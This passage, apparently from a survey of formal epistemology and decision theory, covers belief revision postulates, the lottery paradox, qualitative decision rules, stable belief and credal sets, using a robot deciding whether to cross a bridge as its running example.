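Suppose a robot with order B is at the bridge, sees the camera show "closed", and concludes that it is in state 3. The technician then reports that the camera is faulty, which leaves states 2 and 4. Order B ranks state 2 higher, so the robot should conclude that the bridge is open. But it now has a new belief set, and the postulates allow it to adopt any new order with state 3 at the top. If the new order ranks state 4 above state 2, the robot still believes that the bridge is closed, although its only reason for thinking so was the camera. This violates support consistency,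 even though the robot satisfies all eight postulates.

Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four further postulates, published in their standard form in 1997:

- **DP1:** If q implies p, then (K∗p)∗q = K∗q.
- **DP2:** If q implies ¬p, then (K∗p)∗q = K∗q.
- **DP3:** If K∗q contains p, then so does (K∗p)∗q.
- **DP4:** If K∗q does not contain ¬p, then neither does (K∗p)∗q.

The idea is that learning p may move the states where p is true relative to the states where it is false, but should not change the order within either group. In the technician's case, a faulty camera always shows "closed", so the news of the fault implies the earlier news that the camera shows "closed". DP1 therefore requires the robot to believe what it would have believed if it had heard only about the fault, which is that the bridge is open.

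DP2 is more doubtful. Suppose a dispatcher tells the robot that the bridge is open and the detour is dry, and the robot had no opinion about either. Then it sees that the bridge is closed. This contradicts the dispatcher's statement as a whole, so DP2 requires the robot to believe what it would have believed if the dispatcher had said nothing. It no longer believes that the detour is dry, just when it needs the detour. That is reasonable if the error shows that the dispatcher is unreliable, but less so if the bridge closed a minute after the call.

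Freund and Lehmann also proved that DP2 is incompatible with the AGM postulates if the result of a revision depends only on the old belief set and the news. If an agent revises its beliefs by a contradiction, then by Success and Closure it believes every sentence, whatever it believed before. If it then revises by a tautology, such as "the bridge is open or it isn't", DP2 requires it to return to its original beliefs, because a tautology implies the negation of any contradiction. But all agents have the same belief set after the contradiction, so a function of only that set and the tautology can't return each agent to its own original beliefs.

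Darwiche and Pearl's 1997 version avoids the problem by revising the agent's whole state, including its plausibility order, so two agents can accept the same sentences and still respond differently to the same news. Freund and Lehmann kept to belief sets and proposed a different postulate, that K∗p = K′∗p whenever K and K′ both contain ¬p. This postulate is consistent with the AGM postulates and implies DP1, DP3 and DP4, but it makes the old beliefs irrelevant whenever the news contradicts them. Freund and Lehmann concluded that the AGM framework does not seem the right one for studying repeated revision, which a robot needs if it receives reports all day.

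### Recovery and belief bases

Contraction has postulates of its own, and the most controversial is Recovery:

$$K\subseteq (K\div p)+p$$

Under the Recovery postulate, an agent that gives up p and later accepts it again should get all its old beliefs back. This is plausible for someone who briefly doubts that there is a dollar in their pocket, but much less plausible in an example recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. You read that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learn that the book is a novel and stop believing that she had any children. Later, a reliable source tells you that she did have a child. By Recovery, you must again believe that she had both a son and a daughter. Your original beliefs included "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", which follows from "she had a son", and Recovery requires you to keep that conditional when you stop trusting the book.

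Recovery is harmless for revision. When an agent gives up ¬p to accept p, Recovery requires it to keep sentences of the form "if not p, then…", which all follow from p anyway. Recovery does make a difference for an agent that withdraws a belief without replacing it, such as a robot that has just lost its only source.

One remedy is to work with a belief base, a list of the sentences that the agent believes without deriving them from others. The agent derives its other beliefs from these and drops them when it gives up the sentences they depend on. Suppose Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and, separately, that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. Their belief sets are the same but their belief bases differ, so when they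 learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it and Bob doesn't. A belief base can therefore partly replace recorded justifications. Almeida and Casals consider belief bases the part of the theory that is ready for use in real agents.

For full belief sets, finding a plausible contraction without Recovery is still an open problem. One candidate, "severe withdrawal", has the odd result that beliefs on unrelated subjects affect each other. If someone believes that their car is outside the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, at least one of these beliefs cannot be given up without giving up the other.

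### The priority of new information

Success requires the agent to accept whatever it hears. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, several websites reported that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, and an agent that obeyed Success would have had to believe it.

A defender of the postulate can reply that the agent should revise by a more careful sentence. In the worked example, the robot revised by "the camera shows 'closed'" rather than "the bridge is closed", and used its plausibility order to decide whether to trust the camera. This seems better where feasible, but the plausibility order must then cover every source's possible errors as well as the state of the bridge.

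Other theories drop Success. In Makinson's "screened revision", the agent protects a set of core beliefs and rejects any news that conflicts with them. Bonanno adds an intermediate response and sorts possible news into three classes:

$$K\circ p=\begin{cases}K & \text{if } p \text{ is rejected}\\ K * p & \text{if } p \text{ is credible}\\ K\cap (K * p) & \text{if } p \text{ is allowable}\end{cases}$$

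"Allowable" news is worth taking seriously but not believing outright. Bonanno's example is a detective who has ruled out a suspect, Ann, because of her impeccable past, and then finds evidence against her. The detective stops believing that Ann is innocent without concluding that she is guilty. Similarly, a robot that believes the bridge is open might suspend judgment when a passer-by warns it otherwise. Someone still has to decide which class each piece of news belongs in.

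### Revising by preference

Jon Doyle, who designed the truth maintenance system, argues in *Rational Belief Revision* (1991) that the AGM theory has the wrong standard of rationality. He says its rule of keeping as many beliefs as possible is economic rather than logical, because beliefs are useful for acting and take effort to acquire. If so, an agent should choose its new beliefs by weighing all their advantages and disadvantages. For example, a program might remove only the obvious contradictions if finding the rest takes too long. Sometimes an agent will be better off believing less. Winston Smith in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* would be safer not knowing certain facts, since he faces torture if he reveals that he knows them.

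Doyle checked which of the AGM theory's eight postulates for contraction such an agent must satisfy. Only three are certain to hold: the resulting beliefs are closed under logical consequence, they include nothing new, and they no longer include the unwanted sentence. Vacuity, which says that giving up a sentence the agent never believed changes nothing, can fail because the agent may also drop a burdensome belief. All eight hold if the agent always prefers believing more to believing less. That assumption is reasonable for a robot's beliefs about its route, so Doyle's objection is strongest where storing or computing beliefs takes a lot of memory or time.

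Doyle also objects to how the theory handles ties. If "the map is current" and "the camera works" are equally entrenched and cannot both be true, an AGM agent gives up both, although giving up either would remove the contradiction. Doyle would let the agent choose one to keep. In the bridge example, choosing arbitrarily looks like a mistake. If the sources are equally good, the chance that the bridge is open is about even, so crossing is worth 0 and the detour 4, but a robot that kept "the map is current" would cross.

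A more serious difficulty is where the ranking comes from. We might prefer one belief to another because it is more recent, more specific or more probable, or because it comes from a better authority. These criteria are often silent and sometimes conflict. Doyle and Michael Wellman looked for a general rule that combines them into one ranking and meets five conditions:

- It produces a coherent ranking whatever the individual criteria happen to be.
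- If some criterion favors X over Y and none favors Y over X, the combined ranking favors X.
- The combined ranking of X and Y depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- No single criterion always prevails.
- If any criterion compares X and Y, the combined ranking compares them too.

They proved that no rule meets all five when there are more than two options. The proof adapts Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting, which is separate from his axiom about choice.

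Suppose the robot has conflicting reports from the camera, the dispatcher and the map, and has to decide which to trust:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency | camera | dispatcher | map |
| Authority | dispatcher | map | camera |
| Past accuracy | map | camera | dispatcher |

By majority vote, the camera beats the dispatcher, the dispatcher beats the map, and the map beats the camera. No option is best, and under Doyle's definition of contraction the agent then gives up nothing, so the contradiction remains. The robot could instead apply the criteria in a fixed order, with recency first and the others only to break ties. But then recency always prevails, and Doyle expects that people would have to keep adjusting such a list by hand. One could also try to show that only certain patterns of preference occur in practice. The theorem also assumes that each criterion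 supplies only a ranking. Livingstone, the spacecraft diagnosis program, avoided the problem because it could combine probabilities instead of rankings.

### Letting goals choose the beliefs

Boella, da Costa Pereira and colleagues (2007) propose in *Choosing Your Beliefs* that when several revisions are permissible, the agent should choose the one that lets it achieve the most valuable goals. Their main example is a politician who believes that a liberal policy reduces unemployment and that lower unemployment leads to re-election. A trustworthy adviser says that a liberal policy will not lead to re-election, so the politician must give up one of the two beliefs.

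If the politician gives up the belief that lower unemployment wins elections, there is nothing left to try. If the politician instead gives up the belief about liberal policy, spending more on public works is another way to reduce unemployment. If lower unemployment doesn't win elections, the spending fails, but the politician couldn't have been re-elected anyway. If it does, the politician wins an election that the other revision would have lost. So the politician should keep believing that lower unemployment wins elections.

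The obvious danger is wishful thinking, which Boella and colleagues illustrate with another example. You believe that today is a public holiday and that your favorite restaurant is open, and then learn that it closes on public holidays. If you want to eat there, under their method you give up the belief about the holiday. But if you like holidays even more than the restaurant, a naive version of the method would have you believe that it is a holiday, because your strongest desire would then count as satisfied. They reply that your actions don't affect whether it is a holiday, so you should compare actions in each case. Going to the restaurant might get you dinner, while staying at home won't.

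The reply justifies going to the restaurant, but not believing that it is open. It also works only if a wasted trip does little harm and a holiday is not much more likely than an open restaurant, as Boella and colleagues acknowledge. The robot's choice can end in disaster, unlike the politician's or the diner's. If the robot adopts "the bridge is open" because crossing has the highest payoff, its calculations no longer include the loss of 10 from a closed bridge.

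### Moves of probability zero in games

A version of the zero-probability problem arises in game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. When the equilibrium strategies give some moves zero probability, whether the equilibrium is reasonable can depend on what a player would believe after seeing one of those moves. Bayes's rule does not determine that belief.

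In a game with three players, Ann can go left, go right or stop, which ends the game. If she goes left, Carol moves next. If she goes right, Bob chooses up or down before Carol moves. Carol either accepts or refuses. She knows that Ann didn't stop, but not whether Ann went left, Ann went right and Bob chose up, or Ann went right and Bob chose down. These three possibilities form an information set, a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart.

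| Moves | Ann gets | Bob gets | Carol gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Left, accept | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left, refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, up, accept | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, up, refuse | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right, down, accept | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, down, refuse | 0 | 0 | 1 |

One Nash equilibrium is that Ann stops, Bob would choose up, and Carol would refuse. Ann gets 2 and would get 0 from either alternative. The others never move, so they have nothing to gain by changing. But Carol does better by refusing only if Bob chose down. Since she expected Ann to stop, Bayes's rule doesn't restrict what she may believe if Ann doesn't, and she could conclude that Bob chose down. This would be strange, because Bob always does better with up and the equilibrium has him choosing it.

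Bonanno (2015), in a game theory textbook, excludes such beliefs with a plausibility order on histories, where a history is the sequence of moves so far. Adding a move can never make a history more plausible. At every decision at least one move leaves the plausibility unchanged, and the same moves do so throughout an information set. Chance events always leave it unchanged. A set of strategies and beliefs is AGM-consistent if some order of this kind satisfies two conditions:

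- The moves that players make with positive probability are exactly those that preserve plausibility.
- The histories that a player gives positive probability are exactly the most plausible ones in the information set.

Bob's strategy is to choose up, so "right, up" is as plausible as "right", and "right, down" is less plausible. Carol must therefore give "right, down" probability zero. Whatever probabilities she gives the other two histories, accepting earns her 1 and refusing earns her 0, so she accepts. Ann can now get 3 by going right, 2 by stopping and 1 by going left, so she goes right. The only solution left is "right, up, accept".

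That solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which in Bonanno's definition combines AGM-consistency with two other requirements. Each player's strategy must be best at every information set, given the player's beliefs there. Beliefs must also follow Bayes's rule as far as possible, which means that a surprised player may adopt new probabilities but must update them by Bayes's rule until the next surprise. For example, suppose surprised players give probability 1/4 to one unexpected move and 3/4 to another. If the second move leads to a player who chooses between two actions with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, the three resulting histories have probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

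An older and stricter concept, the sequential equilibrium of David Kreps and Robert Wilson, also excludes Carol's strange belief. It requires the players' beliefs to be the limit of their beliefs in a series of games where everyone makes every possible mistake with a small and shrinking probability. Bonanno objects that such a series is hard to construct and its meaning unclear, and Kreps and Wilson also had doubts about the definition. A plausibility order is easier to interpret, but it assumes that all players share one ranking. Players who face the same surprise therefore agree on which explanations are most plausible, and it is not obvious why they should.

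It is also easier for a computer to check. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, adapted a standard algorithm that repeatedly shifts each player's strategy toward moves that would have done better. Their version keeps the players' beliefs AGM-consistent as it runs. They proved that it works for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and found that it performed well in experiments on other two-player games. Their definition requires Bayes's rule only at information sets that the strategies can reach, so it restricts a surprised player's beliefs somewhat less than the definition in Bonanno's textbook does.

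### Revision with several agents

When several agents work together, one agent's discovery can also affect what the others should believe. In *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)*, Thielscher and Son (2026) represent all the agents' beliefs, including beliefs about other agents' beliefs, in one model. The model is a set of possible worlds with links that show which worlds each agent considers possible. Thielscher and Son adapt the AGM and Darwiche-Pearl postulates to the case where one agent learns something about the world, and test three procedures against them.

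The simplest procedure adds new information if it is compatible with the agent's beliefs. Otherwise it erases every agent's beliefs about the world and starts again from the new information alone. If one robot believed a bridge was open and then learned it was closed, a second robot across town would also lose all its beliefs about the world. This procedure satisfies all the adapted AGM postulates, which shows how little they exclude, but it fails DP2.

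A better procedure does not change the other agents' beliefs about the world. If the agent considered the news possible, the procedure discards the worlds where the news is false. If not, it changes each world the agent considered possible just enough to make the news true. Thielscher and Son proved that this procedure satisfies the AGM postulates, but it satisfies DP1 and DP2 only under extra conditions.

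Their last procedure always changes the worlds and never discards any. It seems to violate Vacuity, although they state that it satisfies every postulate on their list. Suppose a robot considers two worlds possible. In one, the bridge is open and the detour is dry, and in the other, the bridge is closed and the detour is flooded. The robot then learns that the bridge is open. Vacuity requires it to conclude that the detour is dry. But the procedure turns the second world into one where the bridge is open and the detour is flooded, so the robot can't draw that conclusion.

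Changing the worlds would be correct if the robot had learned that somebody had just opened the bridge, since that is no evidence about the detour. Logicians call this updating rather than revision, because the world has changed and the old beliefs may have been right. A robot that receives the message "bridge open" needs to know whether somebody just opened the bridge or it was open all along before it can work out what else to believe.

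## Acting on propositions accepted as true

People often act on their beliefs without estimating probabilities. Someone who believes that the grocery store is closed on Sundays goes on Saturday, without first working out how likely the store is to have changed its hours. A robot that acted on its belief set in the same way would save a lot of calculation. But propositions that are each very likely can be inconsistent when taken together, and a very likely proposition can still be too risky to act on.

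### The lottery paradox

The simplest rule for accepting propositions is to accept any whose probability is above a threshold, such as 0.99. The philosopher Henry Kyburg showed that this rule leads to a contradiction. Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner.

1. Ticket 1 will lose with probability 0.999, so the agent accepts that it will lose.
2. The same goes for every other ticket.
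3. Together these beliefs imply that all the tickets will lose, so the agent accepts that too.
4. The agent also accepts that one ticket will win, because that is certain.

If the threshold is raised to 0.9999, a larger lottery produces the same contradiction. A threshold of 1 avoids the contradiction but lets the agent accept only what it is certain of.

Kyburg's solution was to give up step 3, so that an agent may accept two propositions without accepting their conjunction. Many others blame the threshold rule and say that an agent should believe only that a very likely event is very likely.

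Kyburg's solution is awkward for a robot that makes plans. Suppose a route crosses ten bridges, each open with probability 0.95 independently of the others, and the robot accepts any proposition with probability above 0.9. It accepts separately that each bridge is open, but the probability that all ten are open is about 0.6. If the robot combines these beliefs, it will set out on a blocked route about four times in ten, but if it refuses to combine any of them, it can't plan a route. It needs the probabilities again to know which beliefs it can safely combine.

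### The cost of being wrong

Even a single accepted proposition can lead to a bad decision. At p = 0.9, accepting "the bridge is open" leads the robot to the right choice, since crossing is worth 8 and the detour 4. Suppose instead that trying to cross a closed bridge is worth −100 rather than −10, perhaps because the robot would fall into the river. The evidence about the bridge is the same, but crossing is now worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the robot should take the detour.

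In general, if crossing beats the detour by G when the bridge is open and falls short of it by L when the bridge is closed, the robot should cross only if

$$p>\frac{L}{L+G}$$

With the original payoffs, G is 6 and L is 14, which gives the earlier threshold of 0.7. If L rises to 104, p must exceed about 0.945. No single threshold suits both decisions. At p = 0.9, a threshold of 0.95 would correctly send the robot on the detour when L is 104, but it would also do so when L is 14 and crossing is clearly better.

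### Deciding by plausibility alone

Qualitative decision theory looks for decision rules that an agent can apply without numerical probabilities or utilities. In *Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty* (2013, originally 1997), Dubois, Fargier and Prade study what seems the most natural rule. The agent ranks events by plausibility and outcomes by desirability. It prefers act f to act g if the states in which f does better are jointly more plausible than those in which g does better.

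Under this rule the robot crosses whenever "open" is more plausible than "closed". It crosses whether the loss from finding the bridge closed is 10 or 100, because in both cases the detour does better only if the bridge is closed. Ignoring the size of the loss is a serious defect, and the rule also has a problem with consistency.

If the agent measures plausibility by ordinary probability, its preferences can form a cycle. Fargier and Perny (2013), in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, a follow-up from 1999, give an example with three equally probable states. Suppose the robot has three routes:

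| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North route | best | middle | worst |
| Bridge route | middle | worst | best |
| South route | worst | best | middle |

The north route is better than the bridge route, the bridge route better than the south route, and the south route better than the north route, each with probability 2/3. So the robot's preferences form the same kind of cycle as its majority vote among recency, authority and past accuracy. If the states instead have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the cycle disappears, but only because state 1 is now more probable than the other two combined.

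Dubois and colleagues then asked what follows if strict preference must be transitive. They kept close versions of Savage's first five axioms, except that indifference need not be transitive, and assumed at least three outcomes of different value. From this they proved that if event A is more plausible than B and more plausible than C, and overlaps neither, then A is more plausible than "B or C".

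The proof compares three acts. It is easiest to follow when B and C don't overlap either:

| | In A | In B | In C | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | good | fair | fair | fair |
| Act 2 | fair | good | fair | fair |
| Act 3 | bad | good | good | fair |

Act 1 does better than act 2 in A and worse in B. Since A is more plausible than B, the agent prefers act 1 to act 2. Act 2 does better than act 3 in A and worse in C, so the agent prefers act 2 to act 3. By transitivity, it must prefer act 1 to act 3. But act 1 does better than act 3 only in A and does worse in B and C, so A must be more plausible than B and C together.

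Ordinary probabilities don't have this property. If A has probability 0.4 and B and C have 0.3 each, A is more probable than either but less probable than the two combined. Applied repeatedly, the result implies that a state more plausible than each of a hundred others is also more plausible than all hundred combined. A plausibility order has this property if it ranks each event by its most plausible state, as AGM revision does.

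The result also leads to rules for non-monotonic reasoning. Let "if A, then normally B" mean that "A and B" is more plausible than "A and not B". A similar proof with three acts shows that if A normally means B and A normally means C, then A normally means both B and C, which is the step that failed in the lottery. Dubois and colleagues then add an axiom of unanimity, under which an act that is at least as good given A, and equally good given not-A, is at least as good overall. This gives them all of system P, a standard set of such rules that includes cautious monotonicity. By that rule, if a report normally means that the bridge is closed and also that traffic on the detour is heavy, then seeing the heavy traffic should not make the robot give up the conclusion that the bridge is closed.

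So an agent can have transitive preferences and combine its conclusions safely without any numbers. However, its decisions are poor. Dubois and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Savage, in which a cook has broken five eggs into an omelette and has to decide what to do with a sixth. The numbers only rank the outcomes, with 6 as the best:

| | Egg is fresh | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
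| Break it into the omelette | 6 | 1 |
| Break it into a cup first | 5 | 3 |
| Throw it away | 2 | 4 |

If "fresh" is more plausible, the cook breaks the egg straight into the omelette. If "rotten" is more plausible, the cook throws it away. If the two are equally plausible, the cook is indifferent among all three acts. The cook never has a reason to use the cup, though most people would use it if they had any serious doubt. Dubois and colleagues conclude that the rule is very risky when the agent can rank all the states, because the agent always acts as if the most normal state is the real one. When the agent can rank only some of the states, it has few preferences.

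Fargier and Perny proved a more general result. They assume that an agent's preference between two acts depends only on which act does better in each state, not on how much better it does or on any other alternatives. If strict preference is transitive, outcomes have at least three levels, and the ranking of outcomes is the same in every state that matters, then exactly one set of states is "predominant". The agent prefers an act that does better in every state in this set, whatever happens in other states. If each of two acts does better in some state in the set, the agent has no strict preference between them.

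In voting theory, such an arrangement is an oligarchy, and if the predominant set has only one member, that member is a dictator. The mathematics is close to Arrow's theorem, with states in place of voters. If the agent's preferences must also be complete and its indifference transitive, the states that matter form a strict hierarchy, so the agent can't represent two states as equally plausible. It chooses according to the most plausible state and considers the next only to break a tie.

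The bridge example has only two states, so the theorem leaves three possibilities. If "open" is the predominant state, the robot crosses. If "closed" is predominant, it takes the detour. If both states are in the predominant set, it never strictly prefers either action to the other. In each case, raising the cost of a closed bridge from 10 to 100 makes no difference.

### Ways around the result

Fargier and Perny found that merely forbidding cycles, instead of requiring transitivity, doesn't help much, because some state still has an absolute veto. A more promising option is to set a target and prefer the act that is more likely to reach it. If the robot's target is to arrive undamaged, it takes the detour, which reaches the target in both states. If its target is to earn 10, it crosses. These preferences are transitive, but someone has to choose the target, and here that choice determines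 whether the robot crosses or takes the detour.

Another option is to put plausibility and desirability on one scale. Giang and Shenoy (2013), in *A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility Theory*, discuss a "pessimistic" rule of this kind. Let π(s) be how possible a state is, with 1 for the most plausible, and let u be the desirability of an outcome between 0 and 1. The value of an act is then

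$$V(f)=\min_s \max\{1-\pi(s),\,u(f(s))\}$$

A bad outcome therefore counts fully only in a state that is plausible enough. Suppose "open" has possibility 1 and "closed" 0.3, and the outcomes +10, +4 and −10 have desirability 1, 0.6 and 0. Crossing is worth 0.7 and the detour 0.6, so the robot crosses. If the possibility of "closed" rises to 0.5, the value of crossing drops to 0.5 and the robot takes the detour.

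This rule can also account for a larger loss. The agent sets the desirability of +4 by comparing it with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. If the worst outcome becomes −100, the gamble is less attractive and the desirability of +4 may rise to 0.8, so the robot takes the detour even when "closed" has possibility 0.3. But the agent must then be able to compare the possibility that the bridge is closed with the desirability of the payoff, and purely qualitative rules were supposed to work without that information.

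Giang and Shenoy also object that the pessimistic rule treats a lack of information as bad in itself. If the best and worst outcomes are both fully possible, the rule gives the act a value of 0, the same as if the worst outcome were certain. The robot would be indifferent between trying a bridge that may well be open and driving into the river. Giang and Shenoy's own rule distinguishes the two cases by using pairs of numbers.

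Lehmann's *Generalized Qualitative Probability* lets an agent be undecided between two acts without being indifferent, so events need not all have a place in one ranking. Suppose coin 1 is fair, and all we know about coins 2 and 3 is that coin 2 lands heads more often. Someone betting on heads might be undecided between coins 1 and 2 and between coins 1 and 3, yet prefer coin 2 to coin 3. Lehmann's postulates also let one event be negligible compared with another. They are compatible with ordinary expected utility, with rules under which the most plausible state determines the choice, and with mixtures of the two. In a mixture, the robot could compare "open" and "closed" by expected utility and leave a camera fault out of the calculation until it learned of one. This would also avoid dividing by zero, but the robot would need numbers for every possibility it doesn't neglect.

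### Stable beliefs

Other theorists keep probabilities and look for a better way to get from probabilities to beliefs. Leitgeb (2014), in *The Stability Theory of Belief*, proposes that a belief should have a high probability and keep it when new evidence arrives. A proposition A is stable if

$$P(A\mid E)>\tfrac12\quad\text{for every } E \text{ that is compatible with } A \text{ and has } P(E)>0$$

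The agent's strongest belief must be stable, and the agent accepts everything that follows from it. Since all the agent's beliefs follow from one consistent proposition, they can't contradict each other.

With finitely many states there is an easy test. The evidence most damaging to A leaves only the least probable state in A and all the states outside it. So, unless A is certain, it is stable exactly when its least probable state is more probable than everything outside A together. For four states with probabilities 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, the test gives:

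| Candidate for strongest belief | Its least probable state | Total probability outside it | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | yes |
| State 1 or 2 | 0.25 | 0.15 | yes |
| State 1, 2 or 3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | yes |
| State 1 or 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | no |

"State 1 or 3" has probability 0.7, but it drops to 0.25 if the agent learns that state 1 is false.

The agent can choose any of the stable candidates, depending on how cautious it wants to be. The candidates correspond to thresholds of 0.6, 0.85 and 0.95, all of which work. Other thresholds fail. For example, with a threshold of 0.75, the agent would accept "state 1 or 2", which has probability 0.85, and "state 1, 3 or 4", which has exactly 0.75. Together these imply state 1, whose probability of 0.6 is below the threshold.

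In the fair lottery, every ticket has probability 0.001 of winning. If the agent rules out even one ticket, the probability outside its strongest belief is at least 0.001, and no remaining ticket is more likely than that to win. So the only stable proposition is that one of the 1,000 tickets will win. The agent avoids the contradiction, but it can't believe that any particular ticket will lose.

The usual objection is that this depends on how we divide the possibilities. If we list only two, that ticket 1 wins (probability 0.001) and that some other ticket wins (probability 0.999), then "some other ticket wins" is stable, and the agent may believe that ticket 1 will lose, although nothing about the lottery has changed. One reply is that what we believe does depend on the question we are asking. Someone deciding whether to buy ticket 1 is asking only about that ticket, and it seems natural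 for them to assume it will lose.

The reply is less convincing when the extra detail is irrelevant. Suppose the bridge is open only in state 1 of the four-state example, and the robot starts to distinguish ten equally likely versions of that state, according to which of ten buses is passing. Each version has probability 0.06. The robot can no longer believe that the bridge is open, because 0.06 is less than the 0.4 probability that the bridge is closed. The only state it can still rule out is the one with probability 0.05. A robot that keeps detailed records would therefore have few beliefs unless somebody decided which details to leave out.

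Stability is also connected to expected utility. In *Lecture 3*, a set of slides on stability and action, Leitgeb considers decisions in which every outcome is a complete success or a complete failure. Suppose one action succeeds only in the least probable state the agent hasn't ruled out, and another succeeds in exactly the states it has ruled out. If the agent's beliefs are stable, the first action is more likely to succeed and so has the higher expected utility. Leitgeb's theorem shows that requiring beliefs to guide such decisions well is equivalent to requiring them to be stable.

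The bridge decision is not of this kind, because the detour's payoff lies between the payoffs of crossing when the bridge is open and when it is closed. At p = 0.6, "the bridge is open" is stable, but crossing has an expected payoff of only 2, compared with 4 for the detour. At p = 0.9 the belief is much more secure, but acting on it is still a mistake if trying to cross a closed bridge has a payoff of -100. Stability makes it safe to combine beliefs, but it doesn't depend on what the agent stands to lose.

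### Everyday practical reasoning

In *Foundations of Everyday Practical Reasoning*, Lin (2013) works out when acting on beliefs agrees with maximizing expected utility. In Lin's theory, an agent prefers act a to act b if it believes that a will turn out better, or that a will turn out better if the two acts differ in value at all. Suppose the robot can leave a parcel on a doorstep or in a locker, and the choice matters only if the customer is out. If the robot has no belief about whether the customer is out, but believes that the locker is better in that case, it should use the locker.

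To compare this with expected utility, let δ be the smallest difference in utility between any two outcomes that are not equally good, and Δ the largest. If a turns out better with probability q, given that the acts differ, then a gains at least δ with probability q and loses at most Δ otherwise. So a certainly has the higher expected utility if qδ > (1 − q)Δ, or

$$q>\frac{\Delta}{\Delta+\delta}$$

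Lin proved that the agent's preferences agree with expected utility for every pair of acts with such outcomes only if all its conditional beliefs meet this threshold. The beliefs the agent is certain of must also be exactly those with probability 1.

With the original bridge payoffs, Δ is 20 and δ is 6, so the threshold is about 0.77. At p = 0.9, the robot may believe the bridge is open and may cross it. If a closed bridge means a loss of 100, Δ is 110 and the threshold rises to about 0.948, so 0.9 is no longer high enough. Lin's thresholds are slightly higher than the exact figures of 0.7 and 0.945 because they must work for every pair of acts, not just these two.

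This gives the right answer in both cases, but the threshold is sensitive to small differences in utility. If the robot could also reach an outcome worth 4.1, δ would fall to 0.1 and the original threshold would rise from 0.77 to 0.995. The robot would then have to give up its belief about the bridge because of a trivial difference between two other outcomes. It could round off such small differences, at the risk of an occasional slightly worse choice. It also needs at least rough utilities to calculate the threshold.

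Lin derives system P from weaker assumptions than those of Dubois and colleagues, and does not require that the agent can compare every pair of outcomes. Lin also distinguishes indifference from having no answer. If the robot's beliefs don't determine which act is better, Lin's rules give no answer, and the robot can calculate expected utilities or, if time is short, choose arbitrarily. This seems a sensible way to use plain beliefs, because they settle the easy decisions with little computation and the robot calculates expected utilities only when they don't settle the choice.

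### The kappa-tau logic

Pareschi (2026), in *A Minimal κ–τ Logic for Risk-Sensitive Abduction*, published in August, builds caution into the step from hypothesis to action. Abduction is reasoning from evidence to a possible explanation. Pareschi gives each hypothesis a plausibility between 0 and 1. These scores are not probabilities, so two rival hypotheses can both score 0.8. The logic then compares each score with two limits:

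- A hypothesis below the floor ε is inactive.
- A hypothesis between ε and the threshold τ is "suspended", which means that the agent takes it seriously but does not commit to it.
- A hypothesis at or above τ is fit for commitment, although the agent's policy may also require a margin over its rivals.

The number κ, between −1 and 1, measures how well two hypotheses fit together in one explanation. If they have scores a and b, the score of the combined explanation is

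$$\max(a,b)+\lambda\kappa ab$$

where λ sets how much the fit matters, and the logic cuts off any result below 0 or above 1. Suppose "the river has flooded" scores 0.6, "the bridge is closed" scores 0.5, κ is 0.5 and λ is 1. The combined explanation scores 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. With τ at 0.7, the robot would commit to the combination but to neither part alone.

Pareschi intends this because two hypotheses can explain the evidence better together than separately. But it is a questionable basis for action. A plan that works only if both hypotheses are true can't be more likely to work than either one is to be true, however well they fit together.

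One of Pareschi's examples is a patient who may have either of two diseases, and the treatment for each harms people with the other. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, treating the more probable disease could kill the patient. The doctors should keep both hypotheses open and wait for a decisive test if they can. In another example, an archivist must not destroy the only paper copy of a record without first checking the digital copy, however likely it is to be readable.

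One objection is that expected utility already recommends this caution. Suppose the robot can send a drone to inspect the bridge, which lowers its payoff by 1. The robot then crosses if the bridge is open and takes the detour if not, so inspecting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 − 1 = 8.4. Crossing at once is worth less: 8 with the original payoffs, and −1 if the payoff for trying to cross a closed bridge is −100. The calculation includes waiting for information as one more act and needs no special logic.

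Pareschi concedes that the objection is "technically correct" but replies that probability theory gives only a figure such as 0.97 and leaves the decision to a separate theory, whereas τ is part of the logic, so a conclusion can have the status "plausible, but not yet to be acted on". This could be useful in practice. Pareschi suggests that neural networks could estimate the plausibilities and people could set τ, which would make it easier to check who decided how much risk to take. But including τ in the logic doesn't show that expected utility gives the wrong answer. Pareschi also acknowledges that the logic has no theory of risk. It does not represent actions, losses or the harm caused by delay, and the value of τ has to come from outside the logic.

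The other reply is that expected utility needs probabilities and losses that may be unknown, for example in an unprecedented crisis. This is a better reason to look for an alternative, but the same problem arises in choosing τ. Someone who can't estimate how likely the bridge is to be closed, or how much damage a fall would do, has no obvious way to choose between 0.8 and 0.95.

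## Deciding with a set of probabilities

An agent whose evidence doesn't single out one probability can keep a range of them. In the bridge example, the camera gives p = 0.2 and the map gives p = 0.9, and the robot has no agreed way to combine the two. It can adopt a credal set containing a probability function for every p from 0.2 to 0.9. The philosopher Isaac Levi introduced the term "credal set", and the statistician Peter Walley published a general theory of such sets in 1991. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee in which each member has a precise opinion and the agent believes whatever they all agree on.

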